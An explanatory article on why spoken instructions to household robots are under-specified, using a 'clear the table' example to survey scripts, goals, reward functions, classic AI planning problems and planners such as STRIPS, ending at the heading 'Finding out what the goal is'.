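# Under-specified instructions for robots: where complete task specifications and fixed preference orderings fail

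## What it means to tell a robot what to do

An instruction to a robot describes what a person wants it to do, in program code, numbers or ordinary words. For decades engineers wrote most of these instructions, and they wrote them for factories, where they also controlled nearly everything the robot would touch. Companies now build robots for homes, hospitals and streets. People there speak a short sentence, which leaves out a great deal, and expect the robot to behave sensibly.

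Suppose somebody tells a household robot "clear the table" and leaves the room. On the table are dirty plates, a half-full glass, an open laptop, an unfinished jigsaw and a box of medicine. This is an ordinary command for such a robot. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes two SeeLight S1 robots from the Chinese start-up GigaAI working at the same time in a model apartment in Wuhan, where one of them cleared the table, among other jobs. The robot in the example has only the three words of the command to work from, whereas a human helper would probably see at a glance that the plates go and the jigsaw stays, and might hesitate over the glass.

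### Script, goal, preference ordering, reward function

A course of events is everything that happens from when the robot starts until it stops. We can write it as a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, where each s is a state of the room and each a is the action the robot takes in that state. A *task specification* is a finite description of which courses of events count as doing the task. It has to be finite because somebody has to write, say or store it.

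Logic is one language for describing a robot's task. MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores* describes a system that uses formulas to state what must happen now, eventually, or until something else occurs. From 30 human demonstrations of setting a dinner table, the system derived 25 candidate formulas, each a slightly different specification of what looks like one task.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish what a task is from the language a designer uses to convey it to the machine. They consider several definitions of a task, including a set of acceptable policies (rules that give an action for every state) and a partial ordering of courses of events, which may leave some pairs unranked. Designers can convey a task through scripts, goals, preference orderings or reward functions, which differ in how much work they require from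 the designer.

A *script* lists the actions to take, in order, and includes any branches that its writer thought of in advance. For the table, it might tell the robot to carry each plate to the dishwasher, then carry the glass there if it is empty, or pour it out at the sink first if it is not. The person supplies the objects, the order, the destinations and every condition under which the robot should do something different. The robot decides almost nothing except its grip and arm movements, which ordinary language has few words for. *Types of Verbal Interaction With Instructable Robots* (Crangle, Suppes and Michalowski, 1987) points out that commands usually name results and that nobody can describe in words the exact path to follow across a room. A line such as "pick up the plate" is therefore a small goal for the arm, but the whole is still a script because the person has chosen the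 sequence.

A *goal* is a set of end states that the robot should reach by actions it chooses. The person supplies a test of the finished room, such as "no dirty dishes on the table", and the robot decides on the order, the route and whether to carry the glass with the plates. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls this an achievement goal in its section *Preference*. It also describes maintenance goals, which restrict the route as well as the end because they must hold in every state along the way. In its example, a robot has to bring Sam a cup of coffee and a banana, and must not make a mess or hurt anyone.

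Goals of either kind divide courses of events into successes and failures, without ranking those within either group. A robot that gives up and leaves the plates where they are has failed, and so has one that knocks the jigsaw to the floor and then gives up. Abel and colleagues make the same point with a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

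A *preference ordering* draws such distinctions by ranking outcomes according to which is at least as good as which. It is complete if it ranks every pair. The person supplies the comparisons, and the robot works out which outcomes it can reach and aims for the highest-ranked one. Somebody might rank "plates gone, jigsaw whole" above "plates still there, jigsaw whole", and rank both above "plates gone, jigsaw in pieces". A robot with this ranking leaves the plates alone if it can't get at them without breaking up the jigsaw. If each of the five things on the table (counting the plates as one) can stay, go to the kitchen or go elsewhere in the house, a complete ranking already has to cover 3⁵ = 243 end states. A *fixed preference ordering* is one that somebody writes into the robot before it acts and that nothing the robot later encounters or learns will change.

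A *reward function* gives a number to each state or action, and the robot tries to maximise the total over time. In the standard form that Abel and colleagues study, the total is the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over the time steps t, where R is the reward function and γ is a discount, typically a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The person, usually an engineer, supplies the numbers, and the robot chooses its behaviour based on them.

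When a reward function gives outcomes numbers, the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose that carrying the glass together with the plates saves a trip worth 2 points and raises the chance of a spill from 1 to 5 per cent. If a spill loses 40 points, the added risk takes away 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 points on average, and the robot makes one trip. If a spill loses 60 points, the added risk takes away 2.4, and the robot makes two. Both reward functions put the possible outcomes in the same order. Whoever writes the numbers has to decide how much worse a spill is than a second trip, which people find hard. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier remark about the difficulty of putting a number on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. They also prove that for some tasks no reward function of this form exists.

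### What "clear the table" leaves open

The person who walked out of the room supplied none of these in full. "Clear the table" is closest to a goal, but it is a loose one. The robot could carry everything to the kitchen, including the medicine. Or it could load the plates into the dishwasher, shut the laptop and put it on a shelf, and either slide the jigsaw onto a tray or sweep it back into its box. All of these would clear the table, but the person would be happy with some and angry about others. An *under-specified instruction* is one that several courses of action satisfy, though they are not all equally acceptable to the person who gave it.

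Crangle and colleagues traced this to conditions that speakers take for granted. Someone who asks for the book on the table has no particular path in mind, but if the robot knocks over a chair on the way, it has met the request only partly, or badly. They call these unstated requirements ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") conditions, and which ones apply depends on the situation. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of OSSA, a planning system for household robots, which is told to "clear the table" when there is an apple on it. The system plans to store the apple in the cabinet if it is whole, but asks for more information if somebody has cut it.

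Under-specification is easy to confuse with ambiguity. An *ambiguous* instruction has several readings. "Move the cup to the right of the spoon", an example from Crangle and colleagues, can mean that the cup is now to the right of the spoon or that it should end up there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts this with a man who has three sisters and says he will visit one of them. His sentence has one clear meaning but doesn't specify which sister. A customer who orders filet mignon also hasn't specified cooked or raw, and will complain about a raw one in a restaurant but not at the butcher's. The entry concedes that the line is often hard to draw. "Clear" is a difficult case because one could argue that the verb has a separate after-dinner sense that covers only dishes. Even that reading doesn't specify what to do with the half-full glass. Roboticists also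 tend to use "ambiguous" more broadly than linguists do. Sun and colleagues apply it to "pick up the apple on the table" when there are several apples. For the robot, this is much the same problem as the cup and the spoon, because the person may well have one of a few options in mind and could specify it in a few more words.

A *vague* instruction has no sharp boundary. Sun and colleagues give the example "clean this table thoroughly." At some point the table is thoroughly clean, but no single crumb's removal makes it so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness describes such borderline cases as resistant to inquiry, meaning that looking harder does not resolve them.

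A robot can resolve *ignorance of its surroundings* by looking harder. In another of Sun and colleagues' examples, a robot that cannot see whether the toy car is under the table should move and look. In the running example, the robot may be unable to tell whether the glass on the table holds water or a dissolved dose of the medicine. This uncertainty is about the glass and has nothing to do with the wording of the command. But even if there is only one table, the robot has identified every object on it correctly and nobody cares about crumbs, the robot still has no instruction about the jigsaw.

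Researchers use these words inconsistently, which makes their results harder to compare. *LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, calls a request underspecified when it lacks critical information that the agent must get to succeed. "Clear the table" has nearly the opposite problem, because the robot can satisfy it too easily and in too many ways. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) calls an instruction ambiguous if missing information or a vague description forces the robot to make a hazardous guess or ask for clarification, so the label covers several of the problems above.

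### Open environments and the welding cell

An incomplete instruction does little harm when its author can foresee the situations it leaves out, as with a welding robot in a factory. The Fabricator, a metalworking trade publication, explains that robotic welding systems rely on parts being in the same position every time, and that modular fixtures can repeat a position to within 0.005 inch, about an eighth of a millimetre. The robot need not follow a rigid list of motor commands. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) observes that a welding system may correct its motion by feedback as it works. Its designers have anticipated the kinds of variation it will encounter and have engineered the surrounding factory along with the robot. When something unexpected happens on the production line, human supervisors step in.

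An *open environment* is a setting whose objects, people and events nobody can list completely before the robot acts. *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects* (2026), a paper on robot learning, gives a similar but more technical account: in an open environment, objects and task conditions change, and new features appear, along with kinds of things for which the robot has no category. Whether an environment is open does not depend on its size or tidiness. A warehouse with a million items is closed if every item is in the catalogue and nothing else gets in, while a kitchen is open because a visitor can put anything on the table. In Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*, Guo Renjie, the head of the robotics company Zeroth, calls homes "non-standardized" and says that a robot there faces surroundings that change daily.

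Some environments are more open than others, and people can make them less open. A factory owner pays for fences and fixtures to prevent surprises. A family could in principle agree never to leave a laptop on the table, but it would then be changing its habits to suit the robot.

### From fixed programs to spoken commands

In 1961 General Motors put the Unimate, the first industrial robot, to work on an assembly line in New Jersey. OSHA (1987), the United States workplace safety agency, reported that most robots of its day followed what was nearly a pure script, which a trained operator keyed into a portable control box, the teach pendant, in steps such as up or down, left or right, in or out. Planners, programs that search for actions that lead to a given goal, let the machine choose the steps, though Gammelli and colleagues note that the classical methods searched "well-defined spaces of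 possibilities". Other researchers worked on the wording of commands. Crangle and colleagues describe the Robotic Aid, a machine for physically disabled people. By 1987 its mobile base obeyed English motion commands in a room with fixed furniture, including conditional ones such as an order to stop whenever it came within three feet of the ramp.

Current systems learn the link between words and movement from data. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to work between 2017 and 2019 on agents that navigated by verbal directions. ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks that followed in 2020–21, combined high-level goals with step-by-step instructions. Robots use vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on images and text, to interpret scenes and instructions. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model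 trained further to output robot movements. In a newer approach, a general-purpose language model directs the robot by choosing among learned skills or writing control code. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a contest held in simulated homes, used both approaches, with a vision-language-action model for most tasks and an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14. The agent could solve some tasks that the vision-language-action model could not.

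A good part of what goes wrong with such robots is still poor execution, which better instructions would not fix. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports a claim by the American company Figure that its humanoid tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes not used in its training. In a controlled comparison, Figure put the success rate on whole tasks at 56 per cent. These company figures have not been peer reviewed, and Figure chose the three tasks itself. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) instead tested robots in open-ended scenarios, where part of the job is to work out what needs doing. Vision-language-action models spent most of their time idle or moving aimlessly. Agents with an added planner often gave themselves sensible instructions but then got stuck carrying them out, and one repeated a single subtask until time ran out.

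### Two claims

As execution improves, the problem of the jigsaw remains, and two claims about it need examining. The first is that scripts cannot be complete in open environments: however many branches the engineers write, the robot will meet a situation for which the script provides no action, or provides one that the person would not accept. The second is that engineers cannot fill this gap by giving the robot a preference ordering, fixed in advance, for comparing the actions still available to it. If a fixed ordering could fill the gap, incomplete scripts would be little more than a nuisance for programmers, since the robot could consult its ranking whenever it met a situation that nobody had mentioned.

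## Why a list of steps cannot cover an open environment

Anyone who wants to script the clearing of a table has to decide, before the robot moves, what it should do in every situation it might find there. The argument that nobody can do this for a home has four premises:

1. The right action depends on the situation. Dirty plates should go to the kitchen after dinner, but a plate that somebody is still eating from should stay.
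2. Every feature that makes a difference multiplies the number of situations.
3. The conditions under which a step works have no finite list.
4. The person does not know the situation when giving the instruction. Somebody who calls "clear the table" from the hall may not have seen that a guest left her hearing aid on it, and the engineer who wrote the script has never seen the house.

The conclusion is that no finite script provides an acceptable action for every situation. The word "acceptable" is necessary because a script consisting only of "stand still" provides some action for every situation. The argument depends mostly on the claim that the conditions cannot be put in a finite list. A large number of situations would only make a script long and expensive, which more labour or a better notation might overcome.

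### Counting the situations

Suppose that twenty yes-or-no features matter, such as whether anyone is still eating, whether the glass holds liquid, whether the laptop is running and whether there is a small child in the room. They combine into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 situations. An engineer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 2,913 hours, or 364 eight-hour days. A twenty-first feature would double that. With thirty features, the engineer would need about a thousand years, working eight hours every day. Yes-or-no features also leave out details such as where the glass stands and how full it is.

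Nobody writes programs this way, because general rules compress the table. "Carry a glass with liquid in it separately" settles one matter for all 524,288 situations in which the glass holds liquid. If each of the twenty features called for its own adjustment regardless of the others, twenty rules would replace the million entries. Rules can't compress every table, because there are so many possible tables of a million yes-or-no answers that most take about a million bits to write down in any notation. But the right answers in a household aren't random, so the raw count exaggerates the work.

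Exceptions bring the problem back. "Put dirty plates in the dishwasher" is wrong for a hand-painted plate, a plate of leftovers that somebody is saving, and a saucer with the dog's tablet hidden in cheese. Some exceptions have their own exceptions: the leftovers stay on the table unless they are fish and the cat is in the room. Every exception that depends on a combination of features restores some of the entries that the rule had replaced. The number varies by task and may be small for some. The rules, like the table, can also cover only the features that their author thought of.

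### Steps that work unless something prevents them

Researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to use logic to describe what actions do. A script's author needs to know what actions do, because each step is right only if the earlier steps have left the room as the author expected.

Part of the difficulty is expressing what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the *frame problem*, a name he and Patrick Hayes introduced in 1969. When the robot lifts a plate, the laptop stays open, the jigsaw stays whole and the medicine stays in its box. People take this for granted, but it does not follow logically from a statement that lifting a plate puts the plate in the robot's hand. According to Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, a specification needs roughly one statement for each combination of an action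 and a fact that can change. With twenty such facts and ten actions, that makes 200 statements, most of them about facts that the action does not change.

An action can have indirect effects that its description doesn't mention, and how to account for them is known as the *ramification problem*. If the robot pulls away the placemat, it may also move a jigsaw that has a corner lying on it. If the robot shuts the laptop, it may cut off a video call. If the description of "shut the laptop" mentions only the position of the lid, a robot that assumes everything unmentioned stays the same will expect the call to continue.

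McCarthy's paper introduced the *qualification problem*, which concerns the conditions under which an action has its intended effect. His example is the common-sense rule that people who get into a boat on one bank and propel it to the other will end up on the other bank. The rule fails if the boat leaks or has no oars, and if we add those two conditions, a critic can propose a third, such as that no passing hawk drops dung on the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. Loading a plate into a dishwasher likewise fails if the rack is full, the plate is stuck to the table with syrup, or the cat is sitting on the open door.

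McCarthy in effect challenged anyone to offer a list that nobody else could add to, though he did not prove that the list is endless. An engineer can meet this challenge in a welding cell by bolting things down and keeping animals out, but it is hard to see how anyone could meet it in a home. People cope by ignoring most of the list. Vo and Foo remark that drivers make sure they have the key but never check whether something is blocking the tailpipe.

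Later logics made real progress on the frame problem. The best-known treatment, which Raymond Reiter published in 1991, uses one statement for each fact instead of one for each pair of fact and action. For the glass, it would read roughly like this:

*The glass is on the table after action a if and only if a puts it there, or it was there already and a does not take it away.*

Twenty facts now need twenty statements of this form, and they cover every action. Vo and Foo explain that such solutions assume that actions always succeed and that whoever writes the statements knows every cause that can change each fact. The first assumption sets the qualification problem aside. The second fails when the cat jumps onto the table, unless the writer has listed cats among the things that move glasses. Reiter showed how to write down compactly what one knows about a domain, but nobody knows everything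 about an open environment.

For the qualification problem, McCarthy proposed *circumscription*, a way of concluding that the known obstacles are the only ones. Unlike an ordinary deduction, this conclusion is a conjecture that a new fact can overturn. Making the method precise proved hard. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that such methods went wrong on a simple story in which somebody loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a victim. A logic that keeps abnormal events to a minimum allows the expected outcome, but it also allows a history in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim survives. Researchers found ways to handle this story, but Vo and Foo still described the qualification problem as largely ignored, with a couple of exceptions. Even a method that worked perfectly would not produce a fixed script, because a robot told to "load the plate unless something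 prevents it" would still have to check for obstacles when it got there.

### What the words leave to the listener

A step can also work exactly as its author intended and still not be what the person asked for. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this with a restaurant order, "Bring me a steak with fried potatoes", which he means literally. As Recanati (2002) recounts in *The limits of expressibility*, Searle assumes that the waiter will not deliver the meal to his house, encase the steak in concrete or stuff it into his pockets, although nothing he said rules this out. Searle calls the number of possible misinterpretations "strictly limitless".

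A longer order would not help much. Recanati explains that the unstated assumptions are indefinite in number and that any words added to state one of them rest on further assumptions. Suppose the person says "clear the table, but don't damage the jigsaw," and somebody has sorted the loose pieces by colour beside it. The added words leave unclear whether scooping those pieces into the box counts as damage. Even single words depend on unstated assumptions. Searle observes that "cut" has the same meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", yet someone who uses a knife on the lawn has not obeyed the order. Defining "cut the grass" to require a mower would not solve the problem, because a firm that sells strips of turf would want its lawn sliced.

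Acero (2006), in *Searle y el significado literal*, thinks that Searle's puzzle is not a real one. People learn to order steak by going to restaurants and seeing what happens there, which teaches them what the options are, and a steak in concrete is not among them. On this view, the meaning of the order lies in its use, and it never allowed the odd readings. Acero and Searle disagree about whether this knowledge belongs to the meaning of the words or to a background that surrounds them. Both think that the listener needs it, which matters for a robot because the person's sentence does not state it. Acero's account also suggests that a robot might get this knowledge from a vision-language model, which learns from a great many examples of how people use words. Those examples probably rule out the concrete, but they help less with the jigsaw, since no general custom determines whether this family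 wants to finish it tonight.

Searle had earlier defended the principle that people can say whatever they can mean. Recanati finds this hard to reconcile with the restaurant example, though Searle saw no conflict. If the principle applies to one gap at a time, it doesn't undermine the argument here. A person who notices the jigsaw can say "leave the jigsaw," but a script's author would have to close all such gaps before noticing any of them.

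Yet people write lists of steps for each other all the time, and the lists work. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman explains why in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which begins with two kinds of navigator. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it, and if something unexpected happens, he must change the plan before he responds. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an objective and steers by wind, waves, stars and the sound of the water on the boat. He can point to his objective at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman argues that all human action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, even when it follows a plan. She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the detail because the traveller can also look at the terrain. Similarly, "clear the table, load the dishwasher, wipe up" works for a person, who will look at the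 table and see what the list omits.

McCarthy wanted robots to reason in formal logic, an approach close to the one Suchman criticised, but he made a similar observation. He wrote that experienced air travellers rarely ask in advance how to get from one flight to the next at an unfamiliar airport. They rely on finding the information when they need it.

Suchman went further and called it an "intractable problem" to fix in advance what instructions will mean in actual situations. She had studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system, which its designers had built around plans of what users would be doing. She found that the system's insensitivity to users' particular circumstances was a fundamental limitation. One photocopier from the 1980s is weak evidence about robots with cameras and learned skills, since these robots can observe their surroundings. But a robot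 that has to look at the table to work out what a step requires is using the list as a guide, and the list alone no longer determines what it does.

### Tasks that a vocabulary cannot express

Any specification also needs a vocabulary, which limits it in a different way. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025) analyze this limit in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* for robots with finitely many states, actions and sensor readings. They represent the course of events, including sensor readings, as a *trace*, an infinite sequence x₁, u₁, y₁, x₂, u₂, y₂, …, where x is the true state, u is the robot's action and y is the reading that follows. A task is a set of traces, and a specification has to make it easy to check whether a given trace belongs to that set.

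Designers seldom refer to all three parts of a trace. They may describe only true states ("the robot reaches the kitchen"), only actions and readings ("it turns until the bumper registers contact"), or what the robot can infer, which Sakçak and colleagues represent as the set of states compatible with everything it has done and sensed. Each vocabulary discards some detail. If two traces differ only in that detail, and only one of them counts as doing the task, no description in that vocabulary can distinguish them. In symbols, a task T fits a vocabulary when c⁻¹(c(T)) = T, where c is the function that discards the detail. This means that every trace with the same reduced description as a trace in T must also be in T.

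Their simplest example is a corridor of ten cells. A robot without sensors can move left or right and may have started in any cell. Its task is to visit the leftmost cell, cell 1. This is easy to specify in terms of true states, by requiring that the robot be in cell 1 at some time. Suppose the robot only moves right. It has done the task if it started in cell 1, but not if it started in cell 2. Its actions are the same in both cases and it senses nothing, so no specification in terms of what it does and senses can express the task.

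Conversely, some tasks can be specified in terms of sensor readings but not in terms of true states. For example, a robot might have a sensor that measures the distance to the left-hand wall but sometimes gives the number a minus sign. If the task is to receive at least one negative reading, a specification in terms of true states can't express it, because the robot passes through the same cells whether or not the sign flips.

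Three vocabularies give seven patterns for a task that fits at least one of them. Four of these patterns occur, and the other three are impossible.

| Expressible in true states | Expressible in actions and readings | Expressible in what the robot can infer | Does it occur? | Example from Sakçak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No | |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Receive a reading with the wrong sign |
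| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Receive a light or dark reading that reveals which of two mirror-image places the robot started in |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Visit the end of the corridor without a sensor |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep returning to a goal that the robot has a detector for |

Two of the patterns are impossible for the same reason. The robot infers its possible states from its actions and readings, so any task expressible in inferences is also expressible in actions and readings. In the remaining impossible pattern, a task is expressible in true states and in actions and readings, but not in inferences. Such a task would have to include one trace and exclude another even though the robot would infer the same things in both. Sakçak and colleagues combine the states of the included trace with the actions and readings of the excluded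 one. The result is a possible trace that the task would have to include because of its states and exclude because of its actions and readings.

These results concern the vocabulary of a specification, not the number of situations. The limit can apply even to a script for a small, closed environment with ten cells that anyone could list, so the results don't support the claim that open environments have too many situations to script. They do matter when someone asks a robot without a microphone to clear the table quietly enough not to wake the baby. That condition is easy to state in terms of what is true in the house, but a script that refers only to what this robot does and senses may be unable to express it. A better sensor would help here, but it would not help an author who never thought of the jigsaw.

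### Where scripts are enough

Scripts have advantages. A robot that follows one does the same thing whenever its sensors give the same readings. Engineers can test the branches one by one before anybody relies on the machine, and when something goes wrong they can find the line responsible. The robot also cannot improvise, which can help near a frail patient, where a bad improvisation could cause harm.

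Formal methods can turn this predictability into a guarantee. In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017) translated spoken-style instructions into temporal logic formulas. Software then tried to build a controller that would succeed whatever happened in the environment, within stated assumptions. If it could not, it identified what could make the robot fail and which extra assumption would rule that out. The robot then asked the user to confirm the assumption. In a cube-sorting task, for example, the robot may need to assume that a cube will eventually turn up. The team tested this on two tabletop tasks, sorting cubes into bins and stacking them, with 60 instructions.

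The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as assumed. In the system that Boteanu and colleagues built on, the robot halts if the environment behaves differently. Although a user can confirm that a cube will turn up, nobody can rule out every unforeseen event in a kitchen.

Scripts therefore work best when the environment is closed first, as in a factory or a household dishwasher. The dishwasher's door stays shut while it runs, so it can follow a fixed sequence of steps and almost never has to cope with a surprise, although a person still has to decide what goes into it.

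### Rules that react to what the robot finds

A script can also be a set of rules for choosing an action based on the current situation, regardless of how the robot got there. Researchers began writing such rules in the 1980s. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed *universal plans*, which specify an action in advance for every possible situation. Matthew Ginsberg replied in 1989 with the same counting argument, that in several domains a robot is likely to meet so many different situations that it has to put off most of its planning until it meets them.

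Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* presents a more compact form, the teleo-reactive program, which is a short, ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The robot continually checks the conditions from the top and carries out the action of the first rule whose condition is true. The top condition is the goal, and its action is to do nothing. Every other action normally brings about a condition higher up the list. Nilsson calls such a program universal if at least one condition is also true in every possible situation. A universal program always reaches its goal as long as there are no sensing or execution errors.

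Such programs cope well with considerable disturbance. If somebody else does part of the job, the robot carries on from there, and if something undoes its work, it starts again. Nilsson tried them on simulated robots that built structures out of bars, and on a real wheeled robot with 16 infrared and 16 sonar sensors that followed walls and corridors in an office building. He reports that this robot kept going despite occasional extreme sensor errors, people walking in the hallways and deliberate attempts to confuse it. He gives no success rates, and following a wall is a simple task, but the programs show that a few rules can handle situations the programmer never listed.

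A program for the table could be very short:

1. If nothing is on the table, do nothing.
2. If the robot is at the table, keep moving things from the table onto its trolley.
3. Otherwise, go to the table.

With a large enough trolley, these three rules meet Nilsson's definition of universal. They cover all 1,048,576 situations and any number of others, including those with hearing aids and dogs' tablets. A robot following them also puts the jigsaw on the trolley in pieces, next to the half-full glass and the open laptop. Because it resumes work whenever its goal no longer holds, it will take away the cup of tea that a visitor puts down an hour later.

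Reactive rules therefore handle much of the uncertainty about whether the robot will reach a stated goal, but hardly any of the uncertainty about whether the person would accept how it gets there. Nilsson left open how a program could avoid making certain conditions true while pursuing its goal, and how it should handle priorities among conflicting conditions. The programmer can add a rule about jigsaws above the second line and another about visitors' cups, but that means writing exceptions again.

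## Giving a goal and letting the robot choose its actions

A programmer who writes a script or reactive rules decides in advance what the robot will do in every kind of situation the programmer can distinguish. A planner chooses the robot's actions once the robot is in the situation. Someone gives the planner a goal and a description of what each available action does, and it works out the steps.

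*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes an early and very influential planner of this kind, written at the Stanford Research Institute for a wheeled robot that pushed boxes around a set of rooms. Some researchers saw little point in such a program, since a programmer could easily write by hand every procedure the robot would ever need. Fikes and Nilsson replied that any set of procedures is finite, and that a robot can do a task just beyond that set only by combining the procedures it has. They admitted that the task must not be too far beyond the set, because the number of combinations to search soon becomes unmanageable.

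### A small planner for the table

STRIPS represents the world as a list of facts, each written as a logical statement. An *operator* describes one action. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before the robot can perform the action, its delete list contains facts that may stop being true, and its add list contains facts that become true. The planner treats every other fact as unchanged.

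This last convention was a way around the frame problem. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a note written before the program was finished, compares the approach with Cordell Green's earlier planner, which might have to prove again after every move that a box was still in the same place.

Suppose the household robot has dealt with everything on the table except the jigsaw. An empty tray and the open jigsaw box are within reach of the table, and the robot has three operators:

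| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| *go(m, n)*: go from m to n | robot at m | robot at m | robot at n |
| *slide*: slide the jigsaw onto the tray | robot at table; jigsaw on table; tray empty | jigsaw on table; tray empty | jigsaw off table; jigsaw on tray |
| *sweep*: sweep the jigsaw into its box | robot at table; jigsaw on table; box open | jigsaw on table; jigsaw whole | jigsaw off table; jigsaw in box |

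These are only a few of the preconditions, since nobody could list them all. The initial facts are "robot at door", "jigsaw on table", "jigsaw whole", "tray empty" and "box open". The goal is "jigsaw off table".

The planner first checks whether the goal already follows from the facts. It doesn't, so the planner looks for operators that would add the missing fact, and finds *slide* and *sweep*. Suppose it tries *slide*. One precondition, "robot at table", is false, and this becomes a subgoal. The operator *go(m, table)* would achieve it, and the robot can perform that action if m is the door. The planner now works out the facts that would hold after *go(door, table)*, finds that all the preconditions of *slide* are among them, applies *slide* and checks the goal again. This time the goal holds, and the planner has found a plan:

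1. *go(door, table)*
2. *slide*

If it had tried *sweep* before *slide*, it would have found a different one:

1. *go(door, table)*
2. *sweep*

Both plans have two steps and end with the jigsaw off the table. The planner has the information to tell them apart, because "jigsaw whole" is on the delete list of *sweep*. But a deleted fact affects the choice of plan only if a later step or the goal requires it. Neither does here, so whether the jigsaw survives depends on which operator the program tries first.

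The original STRIPS also returned an odd plan that met its goal. In one of its three test tasks, the robot had to turn on a light switch that it could reach only by standing on a box. In the plan, the robot went to the box, climbed onto it, climbed off, pushed it to the switch, climbed on again and turned on the light. Without the first climb on and off, the plan would have had four steps instead of six. Fikes and Nilsson attribute the extra steps to the search, which followed one line of possibilities a long way before trying others. No real robot carried out the plan, because theirs could neither climb boxes nor work switches.

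### When a step fails

A finished plan is a list of steps, so it can fail for the same reasons as a script. The robot's advantage is that it can compare the plan with what it finds and make a new one. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes PLANEX1, the program that was to carry out the plans. For every point in a plan, it works out a *kernel*, the set of facts on which the rest of the plan depends. The final kernel contains the facts that satisfy the goal. The program calculates the others backwards from there:

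*Kernel before a step = the step's preconditions, plus any facts in the next kernel that the step does not itself add.*

For the plan that uses the tray, this gives three kernels:

- At the end: jigsaw off table.
- Before *slide*: robot at table, jigsaw on table, tray empty.
- Before *go*: robot at door, jigsaw on table, tray empty.

Before each action, PLANEX1 checks the kernels from last to first and continues from the first one whose facts all hold. If somebody takes the jigsaw away while the robot crosses the room, the final kernel holds and the robot stops. If the jigsaw catches on the edge of the tray and stays on the table, the kernel before *slide* still holds, so the robot tries to slide it again. Nilsson's later teleo-reactive programs check their conditions in much the same order, starting from the goal.

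If none of the kernels holds, PLANEX1 calls the planner again and gives it each kernel as a possible target, so that a short detour can bring the robot back to the old plan. Suppose a visitor puts a teapot on the tray just as the robot reaches the table. The tray is no longer empty and the jigsaw is still on the table, so no kernel holds. None of the three operators can empty a tray, which rules out *slide*. The planner can still reach the goal with *sweep*, so it returns a new plan with that single step. The robot recovers from the unforeseen event, as its designers intended, but it breaks up the jigsaw.

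Fikes illustrates the method with a more fortunate example, describing how he expects a run to go. A robot has to push three boxes together, but some of its information about the rooms is wrong. It bumps into a box it didn't know about, photographs it, adds it to its list of facts and plans a route around it. It discovers that two of the boxes are already side by side and skips pushing them together. Then it finds a door closed and plans a new route through two other doors. The planner needs only the operators and up-to-date facts to handle these surprises, whereas a script would need a branch for each one. The example works partly because nobody in it minds which doors the robot uses.

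### Between a script and a goal

Several designs let people specify part of how the robot should reach a goal, while leaving it some choice. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, extended STRIPS so that it could replace the particular objects in a finished plan with placeholders. The planner could then use all or part of the plan as a single action in a later problem, so the robot in effect built up a collection of small scripts from its own solutions.

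Hierarchical task planners begin with a task, such as "clear the table". An author writes *methods*, each of which breaks a task into smaller ones, with conditions for when it applies. The planner keeps choosing methods until only basic actions remain. One method for a jigsaw might be to slide it onto an empty tray, and another to leave it alone if there is no empty tray. A robot with these methods would not sweep the jigsaw into its box when the teapot appeared, because the author wrote no method that includes that action. But the author has to write methods for every kind of object, and a guest's hearing aid may have none. A catch-all method such as "put anything else in the cupboard" would cover the hearing aid, but would probably annoy the guest.

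Belief-desire-intention agents add a commitment to the plan they have chosen. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions differ from desires because an intention settles what to do and limits further deliberation. The agent has beliefs about the room, desires for certain states of affairs, and intentions, which are the plans it has adopted. It typically has a library of plans written by people and selects one whose conditions fit its beliefs. It then keeps to that plan until the plan succeeds, fails or becomes pointless. A robot without this commitment might reconsider every option after each plate and take much longer to finish.

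Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, observe that goals in most planning systems combine aspects of desires and intentions, since adopting a goal usually involves some commitment to pursuing it. Commitment makes behaviour more stable, but it doesn't make the adopted plan a good one. If the library contains the *sweep* plan and the agent's beliefs fit it, the agent will persist with it.

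### Finding out what the goal is

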